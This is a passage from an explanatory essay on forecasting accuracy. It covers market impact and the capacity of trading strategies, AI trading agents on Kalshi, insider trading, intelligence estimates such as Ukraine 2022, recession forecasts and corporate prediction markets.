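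Renaissance couldn't earn Medallion's returns on unlimited amounts of money. At the fund's reported rate before fees, $20 million invested in 1988 would have grown to about $80 trillion by 2018, more than twice the value of all US shares. Renaissance instead paid out the profits and kept the fund at about $10 billion, mostly for its own employees. Its funds for outsiders trade less often and can hold far more money. In 2020, according to press reports, Medallion gained 76% while the largest of those funds lost around a fifth, even though they shared many of the same people and computers.

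### How large trades remove their own profit

The capacity of a trading strategy is the amount of money it can use before its own trades remove its profit. Capacity depends on market impact, the price movement that a trade causes. Large investors usually split a purchase into many small orders and spread them over hours or days, but the total still pushes up the price by roughly

price move = *c* × daily volatility × √(amount bought / amount traded by everyone in a day)

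Daily volatility is the typical size of a day's price change, and *c* is a number close to 1. Because the price moves with the square root of the amount bought, buying four times as much moves it only twice as far, which makes the first few million dollars of a trade surprisingly expensive.

The best evidence for this square-root law comes from Sato and Kanazawa (2024), *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*. They used almost eight years of Tokyo Stock Exchange records that identified the trader behind every order. They estimated the power in the formula separately for 2,299 datasets, each covering one stock in one of two periods, and the average was 0.489. Their method also gave 0.489 on artificial data where the true power was exactly 0.5, so the shortfall was probably due to the method. The law also held on average for 1,293 individual traders,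 despite their different strategies. Across the stocks, *c* averaged 0.84.

These results come from one exchange, and public evidence of this quality is scarcer elsewhere because few exchanges reveal who placed each order. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, found that the law fitted 178 days of trading in Apple shares better than a straight line did. He had to guess which small orders belonged together, and his estimate of *c* fell from 0.69 to 0.34 when he corrected for the bias this caused.

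Researchers still disagree about the cause. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) uses the Tokyo data to argue that the cause is mechanical, because even the individual small orders follow a square-root law. If so, a purchase moves the price whether or not the buyer has useful information, so traders can't avoid the cost by hiding how good their information is.

Suppose Priya correctly expects a share to rise by 0.3%. Its daily volatility is 2%, investors trade $1 billion of it a day, and *c* is 0.75. Her buying raises the price as she goes, so on average she overpays by about two thirds of the total rise she causes.

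| Amount bought | Average overpayment | Gain from the 0.3% rise | Cost of impact | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.1% | $30,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| $40 million | 0.2% | $120,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| $90 million | 0.3% | $270,000 | $270,000 | $0 |
| $160 million | 0.4% | $480,000 | $640,000 | −$160,000 |

Her profit is highest when she buys $40 million of shares. At that point her own orders have moved the price by 0.3%, all of the rise she expected, just as her purchases in the merger example pushed the price up to 50 cents. The table leaves out fees, the cost of selling the shares and competition from others who have noticed the same thing. With Vasaikar's lower estimate of *c*, she could buy nearly five times as much, but the pattern would be the same.

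If Priya expected a rise of 0.6% instead, and was right, she could buy $160 million and make $320,000. Doubling her edge multiplies the profit by eight, so a forecaster who is much better than everyone else can earn far more from each company's shares. But having more than $40 million in the first case, or $160 million in the second, would only help her if she found other mispriced shares.

### AI traders in 2026

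AI systems can search for mispriced contracts far faster than people can, which gives them more bets, but it is harder to establish whether those bets are good enough to make money. In Alpha Arena, a contest that the start-up Nof1 ran in October and November 2025, six language models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money. Two made a profit and four lost about 30% to 60%. The contest lasted less than three weeks and the models are now old, so it is weak evidence about either the winners or the losers.

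Researchers can get more data by replaying past trading. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) lets AI agents trade against recorded Kalshi orders in cryptocurrency, weather and sports markets, and charges them realistic fees. But the people who placed the recorded orders can't respond to the agent, so a replay is likely to overstate the profits of a strategy that other traders would notice in a live market.

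The forecasting company FutureSearch has described how its system picks bets on Kalshi. The system ranks about 3,500 open events by trading volume and screens out unsuitable ones. For each remaining question, six AI agents research different aspects, such as base rates and the best case for each side. Language models then make three separate forecasts, and the system uses the middle one. FutureSearch puts the cost at about $0.60 per question. By Grossman and Stiglitz's reasoning, such a steep fall in the cost of research should make prices more accurate and leave less profit for each researcher.

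FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* (2026) describes a simulated $100,000 portfolio that the company built from 153 of these forecasts on 26 February. The forecast and the price differed enough to trade on in 24 contracts, and the company allotted $4,167 to each. Only eight positions could be filled completely at acceptable prices, and about half of the money stayed unused. The largest disagreement was over whether SpaceX would launch more than 12 rockets that month. The market price implied a 6% chance and the AI's forecast was 45%, but only $60 worth of contracts were available.

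That disagreement may well have been the AI's mistake, because only two days of February were left and traders could count the launches so far. FutureSearch's list also includes two contracts on whether the United States would take control of part of Greenland before 2027, one priced at 41% and the other at 15%. Either the market had made a glaring error or the two contracts had different terms. A system that bets where it disagrees most with the market will tend to bet on its own worst errors as well as the market's.

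AI trading agents have a known weakness in keeping track of dates and contract terms. Free Systems' *Can AI Reason About Politics?* describes its writer's own AI trading agent, which repeatedly confused settled questions with open ones. It also cites a social media report of a bot that lost $100,000 when it detected President Trump saying "fake news" and bought the contract for the wrong week.

The 24 positions were also far from independent. Four of them, with almost a third of the invested money, depended heavily on whether Jasmine Crockett would beat James Talarico in a Texas primary.

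Hindustan Times reported that FutureSearch's Kalshi portfolio, initially worth $100,000, gained 6% between June and September. FutureSearch was only simulating trades in February, and it is unclear whether the later gain involved real money. The company has since listed 214 prediction-market positions. If it had split $100,000 equally among 214 unrelated contracts priced near 50 cents, luck alone would typically move the total by about 7% in either direction. A 6% gain is therefore weak evidence of skill.

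FutureSearch also claims to be beating the stock market by 25%, according to Astral Codex Ten, which adds that this could be luck. The company's published stock portfolio is a paper portfolio that bets on 51 companies and against 231. It leaves out commissions, dividends and the cost of borrowing shares, all of which anyone betting against 231 companies with real money would have to pay. The portfolio is based on a single set of forecasts from August 2025, which predict each company's finances through 2035, so most of them can't have been proved right yet.

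### From $35 to $1.94 million

The developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months was Theo Summer, a co-founder of the forecasting company Preseen. In *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions*, Agarwal (2026) says Summer did this before Preseen was a company. Agarwal led the first investment in Preseen, so he has a stake in its reputation.

Summer multiplied his money about 55,000 times. In a series of fair bets, nobody can have more than a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing that, whatever strategy they use. Kalshi says people have created more than 30 million accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Kalshi Becomes $40 Billion Company With New Funding Round* (2026). If every account holder had started with $35 and gambled as boldly as possible at fair odds, about 540 of them would have done as well as he did. Luck alone would produce far fewer such results in practice, because hardly anyone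 gambles like that and fees make the real odds worse, but the size of his gain doesn't rule out luck.

The number of separate bets would be much better evidence. Steady gains over thousands of small, unrelated bets would be almost impossible without skill, while a few lucky long shots could produce the same total. Hindustan Times' *Kalshi trader ‘Kenobi’ makes nearly $2 million, scores $928K from Nvidia bet* (2026) reports that Edwin Dorsey, a former hedge fund worker, also made nearly $2 million on Kalshi in 2026, almost half of it from one bet. Dorsey may be very skilled, but his total is weaker evidence of skill than the same profit from many bets would be. In Summer's case, Preseen's strong results in forecasting tournaments make skill more likely.

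Even if skill explains all of Summer's returns, he can't sustain them. Another seven months at the same rate would turn $1.94 million into more than $100 billion, while Kalshi puts its trading in political contracts at a little over $8 billion a year. When Astral Codex Ten asked Summer whether he could do it again, he said no, because his AI had already taken the limited easy money on Kalshi. People with similar systems were also starting to compete with him.

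That competition will probably grow. Preseen's other founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are the quickest to buy AI forecasts and that AI systems will soon dominate prediction markets. Mantic, a rival company, says some of its customers already use its forecasts to make trading decisions, but the effect on markets is probably still small. These claims come from companies that sell forecasts, but if they are true, anyone relying on the same forecasts would find it hard to keep profiting from them.

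### Reasoning and access

Some people beat a market by reasoning better about public facts, and others by knowing something that isn't public. The two are easy to confuse because the profit looks the same. In early January 2026, an anonymous trader made $400,000 on Polymarket by betting on the downfall of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. In April, Fortune reported that federal authorities had charged a US Army soldier who made $400,000 from Polymarket bets tied to Maduro's capture.

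In a smaller case of the same kind, the YouTube star MrBeast fired a video editor in March after Kalshi accused the editor of insider trading. According to Fortune, the editor had made $4,000 with "near perfect" success. A forecaster studying thousands of hours of old videos would struggle to match someone who works on the new ones. Accusations and charges aren't proof, but they are a good reason to ask how a trader could have known the outcome before crediting the trader with foresight.

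Traders can also profit by controlling the outcome. In June, Fortune reported accusations that a Spanish football club had bet $600,000 on its own relegation through Kalshi. A club might do this innocently, to insure against the income it would lose. But it also decides which players to field, so its bet would be little evidence of its ability to predict.

To avoid these risks, FutureSearch's system rejects contracts on reality shows that have already been recorded, on celebrities' personal decisions and on anything a bettor could influence. It also rejects sports and cryptocurrency, where FutureSearch expects specialists to have better data. These exclusions are sensible for a trader, but any success would show only that the system can beat the market on questions chosen to suit it.

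Information can also be legal to obtain but expensive. Agarwal says that Preseen collects satellite images, procurement records and diplomatic flight patterns, and that in December 2025 its system detected unusual Russian flights before any published report mentioned them. If that is accurate, some of Preseen's edge comes from gathering facts that others haven't. A rival with better reasoning could work out which facts to look for, but would still have to collect them.

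The US Senate voted unanimously in April 2026 to ban its members and staff from using prediction markets, and the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket are trying to ban insider trading. Some economists object that insiders make prices more accurate. This is true as long as other people keep trading, but insiders profit at their expense. If outsiders lose too often, they will stop trading and paying for research, and the price will reflect only what insiders choose to bet on.

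## What governments and intelligence services have foreseen and missed

Intelligence services exist to collect inside information, which traders can be prosecuted for using. Fingar writes in *Analysis in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that the American agencies have roughly 100,000 employees, about a fifth of them analysts who interpret what the rest gather. It is hard to tell whether the agencies foresee other governments' moves better than outsiders can, as their information should allow. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, complain that the agencies do not systematically check how accurate their estimates were.

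### What a state's forecast is made from

A foreign government's secrets are facts that already exist, so intelligence services can sometimes discover them. Satellite images can show how many tanks are at a border, and an intercepted call may reveal their orders. But a leader who masses tanks in November may not yet have decided whether to use them in February. In that case there is no decision to discover, and analysts can only estimate what the leader will do from past behaviour and the options the army is preparing.

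Confusing these two kinds of question can be dangerous. In September 1962, US agencies judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to base nuclear missiles in Cuba, because the risk was high and Moscow was not known to have done anything like it before. But the Soviet leadership had decided to do it months earlier, and the first missiles had already reached the island. The analysts had estimated what a cautious government would do instead of finding out what the Soviet government had decided.

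Forecasts also change as officials pass them up to the people who use them. *Value of Precision* (2017) describes how military planners put the odds of success at about 30% before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's written report to President Kennedy said only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, said he had expected readers to take this to mean "not too good". Nobody had lied to Kennedy, but the report left out the 30% estimate, and he thought the odds were favourable. The distortion can be much worse where officials fear for their careers.

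### Poor results for experts, good results for analysts

Philip Tetlock, who later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, spent about twenty years on the best-known test of political forecasting and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They gave more than 82,000 probabilities, such as the chances that a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. Most forecasts looked one to five years ahead, and the experts answered questions both inside and outside their own fields.

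Experts who drew on many different ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. But even the best group's forecasts accounted for only about 20% of the variation in outcomes, and good statistical models did far better than any group of people. The study found that specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and had trouble beating simple extrapolation on changes of leader, policy and economic indicators. Many summaries claim it showed that experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, but Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, say it did not.

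The results for a group of Canadian government analysts look very different. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) covers reports that 15 analysts of the Middle East and Africa wrote between 2005 and 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts gave their forecasts probabilities on a scale from 0 to 10, which they removed before the reports went out. Outside experts then determined the outcomes. Of 1,514 forecasts with a number and a clear outcome, 94% were on the right side of 50%. The Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the base rate.

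| | Tetlock's experts | Canadian analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasters | 284 | 15 |
| Who framed the questions | The researcher | The analysts, while writing reports |
| Usual horizon | 1 to 5 years | Up to about a year |
| Variation explained | About 20% (best group) | 76% |
| Typical fault | Overconfidence | Underconfidence |

The 76% figure measures only discrimination. Including the small calibration error, as the *R*² in the earlier Twitter and school-grade studies does, lowers it to 1 − 0.074/0.240, or 69%, which is still remarkably high for political events.

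The most obvious reason for the difference is how the questions were chosen. Tetlock asked his experts questions he thought were worth asking, whether or not the experts had anything useful to say about them, while the analysts wrote their own forecasts. One analyst gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months, a low estimate that would be safe for most pairs of countries. Nobody else forecast the same events, so the study can't show whether a well-read journalist would have scored just as well.

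Some evidence goes against the explanation that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy. Even on the forecasts that Mandel and Barnes's coders rated as harder, the analysts distinguished very well between events that happened and events that didn't. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up that examined 3,622 forecasts, many expressed in words such as "likely", found no support for the explanation either. For example, the analysts were as accurate in their key judgements, the ones they placed at the front of a report, as in the rest. But an important judgement can still be easy, so this doesn't replace a comparison with outsiders.

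The shorter horizon probably helped too, although forecasts of more than six months were no worse than shorter ones. Excluding forecasts that were hard to score seems to have mattered less. About a fifth of the forecasts with numerical probabilities were too vague to be judged clearly right or wrong. When Mandel and Barnes included these with partial scores, the Brier score rose only to 0.090. It rose to 0.097 when they instead added the forecasts without numerical probabilities and treated each as a 50% chance.

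The Canadian analysts also worked under different conditions from Tetlock's experts, who knew that he would analyse their answers anonymously. The analysts had to defend each forecast to a manager, often after consulting colleagues and other officials, and a bad mistake could embarrass them. Mandel and Barnes suggest that this pressure made them too cautious, especially on important questions. Events the analysts called 75% likely happened more often than that. A simple rule that changed 75% to 90%, 25% to 10% and so on cut the average calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. However, Mandel and Barnes tested the rule on the same forecasts they had used to work it out, and it could easily make another agency's forecasts worse.

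### Did superforecasters beat analysts who had secrets?

Superforecasters using only public information are often said to have been 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read secret material. The claim became widely known through David Ignatius's November 2013 column in The Washington Post, *More Chatter Than Needed*. Ignatius attributed it to an unnamed participant in the Good Judgment Project and gave no data.

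The only detailed comparison covers the following months. US agencies were running an internal prediction market in which analysts with access to classified information bet on current events. Seth Goldstein, a manager at IARPA, and his colleagues compared its prices with forecasts from the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions both groups had answered. The project's best method scored about 0.15 and the analysts' market about 0.23, so the project's error was 34.7% lower. These scores are averages over every day a question was open, on the tournament's 0-to-2 scale, so they can't be compared directly with the Canadian figure. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, note that fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius wrote. He must have had another source or a very early look at the results.

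They also acknowledge that the winning forecasts didn't come from superforecasters alone. The project had pooled the answers of superforecasters and thousands of ordinary volunteers. An algorithm gave more weight to people with better records and more expertise, then made the combined forecast more extreme. A standard formula for this last step, which Mandel and Barnes also tried on the Canadian forecasts, turns a forecast *f* into

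*f*ᵃ / (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ)

With *a* = 2.2, the value that suited the Canadians, a forecast of 75% becomes 92%. The adjustment often helps because each person in a crowd has only part of the evidence. If ten people each have a different good reason to expect a coup, and each forecasts 75% based on that reason alone, the right forecast given all ten reasons may be well above 75%.

The analysts' market had no such help. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Misha_Yagudin, 2022), a review for the consultancy Arb Research, points out that the project's own prediction market did only about as well as the analysts' market. The plain average of its volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. Much of the 34.7% may therefore reflect a better way of combining forecasts. The researchers also chose the winning algorithm after seeing the results, although they replied that several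 others came within 2% of it.

Nobody knows how well the analysts in the market represented their profession, and some may have been betting casually on questions outside their specialty. Stastny and Lehner tried to compare the market with the agencies' finished reports in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (2018). Since the reports rarely gave numbers, they asked analysts to estimate the probability each one implied. The market was more accurate, and reading the reports did not improve the readers' own forecasts on average.

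In the commentary *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, Mandel (2019) objected that the readers' own forecasts had been as accurate as the market's. Readers who forecast better also estimated what the reports implied more accurately, with a correlation of 0.98. The original study may therefore have measured the readers' skill more than the reports' accuracy, though a correlation based on only five readers is unreliable.

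AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes Tetlock as saying that the project beat the analysts' market by 25 or 30%, about the same margin by which superforecasters beat the project's own market. This is indirect evidence that superforecasters would have beaten the analysts, but nobody tested the two groups against each other on the same platform.

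Still, it is surprising that access to secrets gave the analysts no clear advantage when both groups used a market. One reason may be that tournament questions must be about events the public can later verify, and secret information may be little help in predicting many of them. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment concedes in Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* that his forecasters don't add much to decisions that do depend on secret information.

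### Ukraine, 2022

US intelligence agencies foresaw Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In autumn 2021, they saw Russian troops gathering near the border and obtained intelligence about their purpose. In early November, the CIA's director, William Burns, flew to Moscow to warn the Russian leadership against attacking. On 3 December, The Washington Post published an American assessment that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, perhaps early in 2022. On 18 February 2022, President Biden said he was convinced that President Putin had decided to invade and would target Kyiv. The invasion began six days later.

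Few other governments expected Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when it began and had to leave by road. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later told Le Monde that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options.

The French were right about the cost, and this seems to be what misled them. In an invented example, suppose a quick victory is worth 10 to a leader and a long war costs 30. If *p* is the chance of a quick victory, attacking is worthwhile when

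10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) > 0

which means that *p* must be above 0.75. An analyst who correctly puts *p* at 0.2, and assumes that the leader knows this too, will forecast peace. But if the leader believes that *p* is 0.9, he will attack. To forecast a decision, an analyst needs to know what the leader believes, including his mistakes. To forecast the war, the analyst has to correct those mistakes.

The United States foresaw Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine but misjudged how well each side would fight. According to press reports, General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, told members of Congress in early February that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Ukraine held the city, and Russian troops had left the area around it by early April. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the Senate that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this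 had been a bad assessment. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, said the agencies had also done less well at predicting the Russian army's problems.

The pessimists had reasons for their view. The Royal United Services Institute, a London research institute, later estimated that Russian troops north of Kyiv had outnumbered the defenders by 12 to 1. American officials may also have been overcorrecting for the opposite mistake they had just made in Afghanistan, where the army they had trained collapsed in August 2021, much faster than most of them had expected.

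Will to fight is hard to measure in advance because it depends partly on early events in the war. Ukrainian troops stopped Russia from flying large reinforcements into Hostomel airport near Kyiv, and President Zelensky stayed in the capital. Both probably encouraged other Ukrainians to fight and foreign governments to send more weapons, which made further resistance easier. As with the early downloads in the Music Lab experiment, small differences in the first days may have had large effects later. A spy could have learned of Putin's decision from a handful of people in the Kremlin, but not how the war would go, because nobody knew that.

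Moscow made the worst forecast, although it controlled the decision to invade. The same institute found that Russia had planned to complete the invasion in about ten days. The plan depended on Ukraine's leaders fleeing or giving up and most of the population staying passive. Public evidence suggested that many Ukrainians would resist. In a poll by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology in December 2021, a third of Ukrainians said they would resist a Russian invasion of their town with weapons, and about a fifth said they would resist in other ways. People don't always do what they tell pollsters, but even a fraction of that number would have been a serious problem for an army that expected little resistance.

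It is not certain why the Kremlin got this wrong. Russian intelligence officers had spent years cultivating sympathisers in Ukraine, and had reason to report that the money was well spent. Three days before the invasion, at a televised meeting about recognising two breakaway regions of Ukraine, Putin scolded his foreign intelligence chief for hesitating. Officials who watched that would have been reluctant to bring him bad news. Secrecy made the decision to invade harder for foreigners to predict, but it also made the war harder to win, because many units learned that they were going to war only hours before they crossed the border and had no time to prepare for serious fighting.

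Washington's warning that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022 was an impressive success, but it is one case. A fair count would include earlier alarms, such as the Russian build-up of spring 2021, which worried American commanders and ended without an invasion. It would also include any other occasions on which the governments that doubted the 2022 warning had been right to be sceptical.

### Warnings from statistics

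Statistical systems avoid some of these problems, because a wish to please a patron doesn't sway their calculations and their makers can score every forecast. In 2010, Jack Goldstone and colleagues published a model from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA. The model used only a country's type of government, its infant mortality rate, whether it had many neighbours at war and whether the state discriminated against minorities. It was more than 80% accurate at distinguishing, two years ahead, countries that would suffer civil war or a collapse of government from those that would stay stable.

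A model that correctly classifies 80% of both unstable and stable countries will still give mostly false alarms if crises are rare. Suppose a crisis begins in 4 of 160 countries over two years. The model will catch about three of the four crises, but it will also flag about 31 of the 156 stable countries, so only about one warning in eleven will be followed by a crisis. These warnings could still help a government decide which embassies to ask for more reports, but they would be a poor reason to send troops.

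Many systems now forecast how violent a place will be instead of whether it will see violence. VIEWS, run by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. It covers countries worldwide and, in Africa and the Middle East, squares of land about 55 km across. The team held a competition to forecast changes in violence in Africa from October 2020 to March 2021, and a simple combination of the entries did better than the average entry.

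When conflict forecasts are accurate, it is mainly because violence tends to continue where it has recently occurred. Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh therefore call outbreaks in previously peaceful countries the "hard problem" of conflict forecasting. They trained a system on more than four million newspaper articles to detect early signs of conflict from the subjects covered. This adds useful information for peaceful countries, but false alarms remain common. Full-scale invasions are even harder to forecast, because too few have occurred in recent decades for a model to learn much from them. The troops around Ukraine were a strong warning sign, but people had to recognise their importance with few similar cases to compare.

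### Recessions

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compares forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) with the average forecast of private economists for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It defines a recession as a calendar year in which a country's output fell. There were 153 recessions, which made up 12% of all the years in the data.

| When economists made the forecast | Recessions missed by private forecasters (of 153) | Recessions missed by the IMF (of 153) |
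|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 147 |
| October of the year before | 139 | 136 |
| April of the same year | 69 | 72 |
| October of the same year | 35 | 40 |

In April of the year before a recession, the average forecast was about 3% growth. Even in October of the recession year, forecasters missed about a quarter of recessions. The IMF's access to governments gave it no visible advantage over private economists. False alarms were rare. In April, private economists wrongly forecast a recession for the following year 8 times in 1,153 chances.

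These figures make the forecasters look somewhat worse than they were. A growth forecast is a single number, usually the one the economist considers most likely. An economist who correctly put the chance of recession at 30%, two and a half times the base rate, would still forecast growth, and if the recession came, that forecast would be recorded in the table as a miss. Economists who published probabilities could get credit for such a warning.

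But the way forecasters revised their numbers also suggests a real fault. They usually began lowering them around the middle of the year before a recession, then kept lowering them in small steps. If a cut this month makes another cut next month likely, the forecaster should have made a bigger cut the first time. An and colleagues considered whether economists lack the information to do better or avoid bold forecasts for fear of embarrassment. Forecasters missed strong booms in much the same way, which suggests that they have trouble with any unusual year. Leaving out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis made little difference, so unforeseeable financial crises don't fully explain the failures.

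In a later count covering more countries, the economist Andrew Brigden found that the IMF had forecast fewer than a quarter of the downturns since 1988, even by the spring of the year in which they occurred (BNN Bloomberg, 2019). He said the IMF had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead.

Forecasters have since made both kinds of error, missing a recession and predicting one that didn't happen. In January 2020, the IMF expected the world economy to grow by 3.3% that year, but the pandemic made it shrink by about 3%. No economic model could have foreseen that. In November 2022, the Bank of England projected that British output would fall until the middle of 2024, but output grew slightly over 2023 as a whole. An economist who predicted more recessions after reading An and colleagues would have caught more of them, but also raised more false alarms like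 the Bank's.

### Forecasts of up to 25 years

There is little evidence on whether forecasts of several decades can be accurate, though economists' failure to predict recessions a year ahead may make them seem hopeless. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that most arguments on the subject rely on a few hand-picked successes or failures, and that anyone who sets up a proper experiment has to wait at least ten years for the results.

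Tetlock had set up a test of long-range forecasts almost by accident. In 1988 and 1997, he asked some of his experts how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he also asked about changes to national borders. He and his colleagues scored the answers after the last deadline passed in 2022. They had picked subjects that change slowly enough to give forecasters a fair chance, but not so slowly that "no change" was always right.

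Such questions require forecasters to add up risk over time. If an event has a constant chance *f* of happening in each period, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once in *T* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ

An event with a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period has a 41% chance of happening at least once in 25 years. People tend to underestimate how quickly this risk builds up, and may give 10% for five years but only 15% for 25.

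Specialists on nuclear weapons were better than other experts at predicting which countries would acquire them. *Exploring the Limits on Meliorism*, the team's reply to commentators, calls this a surprise and says the advantage held for forecasts up to 25 years ahead. Specialists on borders had no such advantage, and accuracy fell faster over longer periods on subjects where expertise hadn't helped with shorter forecasts. One possible reason for the difference is that a nuclear programme needs years of visible work on reactors and enrichment plants, while a state can break up within months.

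*Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, one of the commentaries, credits the study with scoring a whole set of forecasts instead of choosing a memorable one. But Tetlock and colleagues warn that the samples were small, the measure of expertise was crude and the forecasters were in a hurry. The result also depends on how events turned out. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired the bomb by 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

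After 1997, only three countries met the study's criteria of declaring themselves nuclear powers and carrying out a verifiable explosion: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. No other country did so, so the last 16 years of the 25-year forecasts made in 1997 tested only whether experts could identify countries that would not build a bomb.

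## How well executives and investors foresee the fate of companies

Before a carmaker builds a factory, its managers have to forecast how many cars people will buy. That depends on whether a recession is coming, what rivals will launch and whether the carmaker's own new model will be ready on time, so they have to forecast those too. They have much the same economic data as everyone else. Rivals hide their plans and may change them in response to what the carmaker does. The managers know far more about their own projects than any outsider, but they can also influence them, so a forecast that the new model will be ready in June is partly a promise.

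### Finance chiefs

In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey tested how well senior financial executives judge their own uncertainty. Every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, they asked executives, mostly the finance chiefs of US companies, to predict the return on the S&P 500 over the next year. Each executive gave a range that they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below and a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. If the executives had judged their uncertainty well, the return would have landed within the range about 80% of the time. In 13,346 forecasts, it did so only 36.3% of the time.

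*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) added later surveys, in which 24.0% of returns fell within the finance chiefs' ranges, compared with 31.5% over the whole period. Their average forecast and the average return were both about 5.0%, so they weren't too optimistic, but their ranges were too narrow. The ranges averaged 14.3 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of yearly returns since 1950 covers 40.6 points. This accounts for nearly all of the misses. Yearly returns had a standard deviation of 17.1%, and if they follow a bell curve, a range of 14.3 points centred in the right place will contain about 32% of them.

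This evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because everyone who answers the same survey is predicting the same return, and the first 40 surveys covered only about ten separate years. None of the 280 finance chiefs who answered in early 2008 gave a range that included the crash that followed. But the crash doesn't explain all the misses, since even in the calmest quarters only 59% of returns fell inside the ranges.

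Finance chiefs aren't hired to predict the stock market, but Ben-David and colleagues found that they also gave very narrow ranges for the returns on their own companies' projects. Those who were most overconfident about the market tended to be overconfident about their projects too. The companies of these executives invested and borrowed more, although the study can't show that overconfidence was the cause.

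Experience helped little. Finance chiefs whose forecast range missed the outcome widened their next one by about two points, when it needed to be nearly 30 points wider. By their ninth miss, they didn't widen it at all. Ben-David and colleagues cite a theory that overconfident managers take big risks and are either promoted or fired, while cautious ones stay in the middle. This could explain how overconfident finance chiefs reach the top.

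### Betting inside the company

A company's employees may know things that its executives don't. An engineer may realise that a product will be late long before anyone tells the boss. Some companies have tried to collect this knowledge by letting employees bet on questions about the company, usually with play money and small prizes. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) examines three of the largest attempts.

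| | Google | Ford | Koch Industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could bet | All employees | Staff with relevant expertise | 58 invited employees, of whom 57 took part |
| Main subjects | Company goals, such as launch dates and user numbers | Weekly sales and the appeal of new features | The economy, commodity prices and politics |
| Rewards | $10,000 of raffle prizes a quarter | A few $100 gift cards | Publicity for the best traders |
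| Main biases | Optimism, overreaction to news | Optimism about features, overreaction in sales | Very slight |

The fairest test was at Ford, which pays experts to forecast sales because it has to order parts in advance. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared the experts' forecasts for six vehicle lines with forecasts from the company's prediction market just before the experts issued theirs. The market's average squared error was 25% lower, so its typical error was about 13% smaller. With only 13 weeks of data, luck could explain the difference (p = 0.104). Prediction markets at Google and Koch also did better than in-house experts, but those experts were only setting up the markets' questions and may not have tried as hard.

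Google employees were too optimistic about Google. People working on a project, and their friends, tended to bet on its success. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found that new employees also tended to be optimistic, and that the bias was stronger on days when Google's share price was rising. At Ford, traders gave proposed features with mixed support among employees a fair chance of attracting enough interest from focus groups, but none did. The biases at Google and in Ford's markets for predicting sales disappeared over time, as traders gained experience and the worse ones dropped out.

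One prediction market at Google helped to change the outcome it was forecasting. The company had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for an important new project, and employees were betting heavily that it would fail again. One of Google's existing senior executives joked at a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". Management looked into the problem, changed its plans and made the hire that quarter. The bets on failure lost, but they may have been the most useful forecasts the market produced.

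### Why companies drop these markets

When economists discussed these results in 2015, Robin Hanson, who had run one of the first corporate prediction markets, objected that the companies had discontinued their markets, according to Information Transfer Economics (2015). If the markets beat the experts, it is puzzling that managers didn't fight to keep them. Koch's market, however, was still running when Cowgill and Zitzewitz wrote their 2013 draft.

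In *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, Schwarz, an insider, explains that Google meant its first market, which opened in 2005, to become a public product. Gambling laws prevented this, and Google closed the market in 2011 after lobbying in Washington failed. Schwarz started a second one in 2020 and spent almost three years persuading managers to support it, even though about 15,000 employees placed bets.

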